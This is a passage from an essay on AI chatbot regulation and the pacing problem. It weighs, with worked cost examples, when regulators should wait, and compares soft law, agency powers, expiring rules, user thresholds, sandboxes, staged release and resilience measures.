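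The evidence improves with time mainly because people have used the technology for longer, and less because there are more users. In July 2023, a survey of 5,000 adults would have included about 900 people who had used ChatGPT, compared with about 2,200 in February 2026. If 2 per cent of them reported some harm, the margin of error on that figure would shrink only from about 0.9 to 0.6 percentage points. In July 2023, however, nobody had used ChatGPT for longer than eight months, so no study could have shown what three years of use does to a pupil's writing. A legislature could have acted on good evidence about data leaks at that point, when 18 per cent of adults had used ChatGPT, but it would have been guessing about slow effects on learning.

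### When is it worth waiting?

Rinehart argues that waiting has value. In finance, a real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. A company that can delay building a factory until it knows the demand holds a valuable option, which it gives up when it starts building. A regulator likewise holds an option to regulate, and if it uses that option too early, it loses the chance to learn where the problems are. Rinehart concludes that the best response to a widening gap is often to wait.

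The argument is sound, but its conclusion depends on numbers that Rinehart does not supply. In an invented example, a state sees a 30 per cent chance that a new kind of chatbot is harmful. A harmful chatbot would do $200 million of damage if the state never acted. A rule adopted today would prevent all of that damage, but it would cost $40 million in compliance and lost benefits whether or not the chatbot is harmful. If the state waits two years, it will learn whether the chatbot is harmful and can adopt the rule only if it is.

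| | Chatbot spreads slowly | Chatbot spreads quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the rule today | $40m | $40m |
| Damage during the wait, if the chatbot is harmful | $20m | $60m |
| Cost of the rule after the wait | $40m | $90m |
| Expected cost of acting today | $40m | $40m |
| Expected cost of waiting | 0.3 × (20 + 40) = $18m | 0.3 × (60 + 90) = $45m |

Waiting wins easily in the slow case and loses narrowly in the fast one. More generally, it is better to wait when

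$$p\,(D + C_{\text{late}}) < C_{\text{now}}$$

where *p* is the chance that the product is harmful, *D* is the damage it would do during the wait, and the two *C*s are the cost of the rule later and now. In the slow case the state should wait unless it thinks the chance of harm is above 67 per cent. In the fast case the threshold drops to 27 per cent. Fast adoption does weaken the case for waiting, as believers in the pacing problem claim, but it does not remove it.

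The example assumes that a rule written today would work. If the state guesses wrong about the kind of harm and prevents only half the damage, acting today costs 40 + 0.3 × 100, or $70 million. That is more than the cost of waiting, and even more than the $60 million expected cost of never acting. A chatbot law written in early 2023 could easily have targeted the wrong kind of harm.

It also assumes that the state learns something by waiting. If the state collects no evidence, it will still put the chance of harm at 30 per cent after two years in the fast case. By then the rule would cost $90 million and prevent an expected $42 million of further damage, so the state should no longer adopt it, even though it should have done so at the start.

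The main weakness in the case for waiting is that waiting is useful only if lawmakers watch for the right moment and can act when it comes. The US Congress still has not passed a general privacy law, decades after the internet opened to commercial traffic. Rinehart also acknowledges that waiting leaves companies uncertain about the rules they will face. Large companies sometimes ask for regulation for this reason, since one federal law can be cheaper for them than many state laws and lawsuits.

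### What follows from the argument

Institutions have options other than acting faster or slowing adoption. They can make their mistakes less expensive to correct, or reduce the damage done while they are deciding. Collingridge preferred decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and fix it at little expense.

There are several designs for controlling technology early, and they shorten different delays. Thierer complains, however, that scholars who call for early control rarely provide a detailed plan.

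### Soft law

Guidelines, codes and voluntary standards, known as soft law, shorten the time to a first rule because nobody has to pass a statute. Marchant argues for them in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021). He recalls that around 2006 people insisted only binding law could govern nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small materials. Fifteen years later, the United States still had no law specific to it. Thierer also sees a gradual move from binding law to soft law in many new fields.

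The usual drawback of soft law is weak compliance. Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft-law programmes on AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for enforcing their commitments. Marchant's best example of success is stem-cell research, where leading journals publish only work that follows agreed standards. The same journals have had much less success in getting authors to disclose their use of chatbots. This is probably because the US National Academies' guidelines created a committee at each research institution to oversee stem-cell research, but no committee checks how scientists write their papers.

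Soft law also lets the people who write it choose which questions to address. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. In *CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha point out that the meeting dealt with accidental escapes from the laboratory but left out ethics, biological weapons and the deliberate release of modified organisms. Self-regulation helped the scientists avoid national legislation, but bitter disputes over genetically modified crops later reopened many of the questions they had set aside. Voluntary rules written by AI companies carry the same risk, particularly where following them would reduce profits, as Marchant acknowledges.

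Soft law can also be slow. In ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), Chris Meserole, head of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, complains that an international standard on managing AI risks took four to five years. That is longer than the EU took to pass the AI Act.

### Standing powers for agencies

An agency that already has broad powers can act without waiting for new legislation. Italy's regulator took four months to act against ChatGPT, and the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission issued guidance on AI in hiring in 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Nelson, a former White House science official who wants stronger oversight of AI, calls existing law the most immediate answer to the supposed lag. Rinehart cites existing powers as a reason not to pass new laws. This approach is easier to adopt than most because both sides support it, although Nelson and Rinehart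 would probably disagree about how often an agency should use its powers.

Agencies can also write some rules faster. Margan describes direct final rulemaking, in which an American agency publishes a final rule that takes effect unless someone objects within a set period. This suits minor changes that nobody opposes, so it is unlikely to work for a rule on chatbots. In negotiated rulemaking, companies and public groups agree on a draft before the agency proposes it. This takes more work at the start but is meant to reduce disputes later.

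The drawback of standing powers is that a few officials make many of the decisions, and their successors can reverse them. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in early 2025, and the Federal Trade Commission cancelled its own order against the writing tool Rytr that December. A court can also find that an agency exceeded its powers, as happened in Italy.

Powers to demand information carry less of this risk, because they forbid nothing. Suppose that in the fast case above, a $3 million reporting duty lets the state learn the answer in one year instead of two. This reduces the damage during the wait to $30 million and the cost of the later rule to $65 million. The expected cost is 3 + 0.3 × (30 + 65), or $31.5 million, which is less than that of either acting today or waiting without the duty. The FTC's 2025 order to seven companies about companion chatbots used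 such a power, but it came 33 months after ChatGPT's release. If the agency had sent it in early 2023, legislators might have known what to look for.

### Rules that expire or need review

An end date makes a mistaken rule quicker to remove, because the rule lapses unless someone renews it. It may also make a rule quicker to adopt, since opponents may accept a temporary rule when they would resist a permanent one. New York City's one-year moratorium on AI for younger pupils is an example. Its value will depend on whether the city collects data during the year, since otherwise officials will repeat the same argument with no better evidence.

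American copyright law has a longer record of regular review. Since 2000, officials have decided every three years which exceptions to allow to a ban on breaking digital locks. Each exception lapses unless they renew it. In 2012 they declined to renew one that let people unlock newly bought mobile phones for use on another network, and Congress passed a law in 2014 to restore it. Regular review kept the rules open to change, but it also meant that consumers could lose a right and that their advocates had to argue for it again every three years. Companies with permanent legal departments can take part in repeated reviews more easily than volunteers can.

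A milder version is to number editions like software. Nelson praises the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for publishing its voluntary guide to AI risks in 2023 as version 1.0, signalling to readers that the guide would be revised. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha favour repeated review for a different reason. They think the public should be able to return to the original questions as it gains experience of a technology, and not only review the details of the rules or whether they work.

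### Duties that start at a number of users

A legislature can write a duty into law while a product is small and have it take effect when the product reaches a stated size. This sets in advance how widely adopted the product will be when the duty begins, and it saves the months legislators would otherwise spend noticing the growth and reacting to it. It also spares small companies the burden. In 2021 Chatham House welcomed recent British and EU proposals that could vary duties by a company's size and reach.

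The EU's Digital Services Act is the main test of using a user threshold to trigger regulation. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, must assess and reduce the risks they create for society and pay for independent audits. These duties start four months after the European Commission formally names a service. The Commission named X, then called Twitter, in the first group in April 2023, but the first fine came in December 2025. The threshold started the duties almost automatically but did not speed up enforcement.

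Whether a service meets the user threshold in the EU's Digital Services Act also depends on what counts as a user and as a service. OpenAI reported about 41 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to March 2025, just under the threshold, and about 120 million for the next six months. Those figures exclude people who use ChatGPT without searching the web, and the Act's categories of platform and search engine were not written for chatbots. California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 avoids the category problem by directly covering generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users.

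A threshold based on the number of users suits harms that come from scale, such as the spread of false information, better than harms to a small, vulnerable group. A companion app with 200,000 lonely teenage users may need rules more urgently than a translation tool with 50 million users.

### Supervised trials and staged release

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a product on a limited number of customers while a regulator watches, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. Britain's financial regulator opened one in 2016, and Chatham House lists France, Norway and the United Kingdom among the countries using sandboxes for AI or personal data. Currie and colleagues favour them because regulators can assess risks while a product is still in development. Sandboxes shorten the time officials need to understand a technology, but they require a lot of staff, and Chatham House doubts that every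 state has enough.

Companies can do something similar on their own by staging releases. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in steps between February and November 2019, citing the risk of misuse, and kept a waiting list for GPT-3 until late 2021. Staged release slows early adoption, when a few months can greatly change how many people a later rule affects. It also gives competitors time to overtake the company, and the company alone decides when the evidence is good enough to continue. China's compulsory security assessment gives that decision to the state, which then also controls what chatbots may say.

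Sandboxes and staged release are both bad at finding rare harms. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 people has less than a 10 per cent chance of including a single case. It takes about 30,000 users to raise the chance to 95 per cent, and someone would still have to recognise that the chatbot was the cause. Even a much larger trial would miss harms that develop over years, or that appear only when most of a school class uses the product. These methods are therefore better for catching faults such as data leaks than for predicting effects on society.

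A broader way to slow things down is to pause development. In 2023 some 30,000 people signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause for six months any work on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, so that governance could catch up. The laboratories did not pause. Even if they had, people would have kept adopting the chatbots already on the market, so the pause would have done little to help governance catch up with consumer use.

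### Coping with harm

Institutions can also prepare for harms they do not expect to prevent. Schools can move important assessments into supervised rooms, editors can check that references exist, and health services can train staff to ask patients about chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to change society slowly, favour building this kind of resilience over restricting the technology. Thierer similarly expects societies to "muddle through", as they have with earlier inventions.

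Coping measures reduce the damage done before rules arrive, which can change whether waiting is worthwhile. If they halve the damage in the fast case, from $60 million to $30 million, the expected cost of waiting falls from $45 million to $36 million. Waiting is then cheaper than acting today, provided the measures cost less than $4 million. They also limit damage from products made by companies that ignore the rules or operate abroad.

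The burden, however, falls on people who did not create the problem. A teacher who replaces essays with oral exams has to find time for them, and pupils get less practice at writing something long. The AI company bears none of this burden unless a government taxes it or makes it liable. Some harms are also unacceptable however well institutions prepare. Schools can restore a fair test of writing within a term by supervising exams, but nobody can undo a suicide. New York and California chose binding duties to address suicide.
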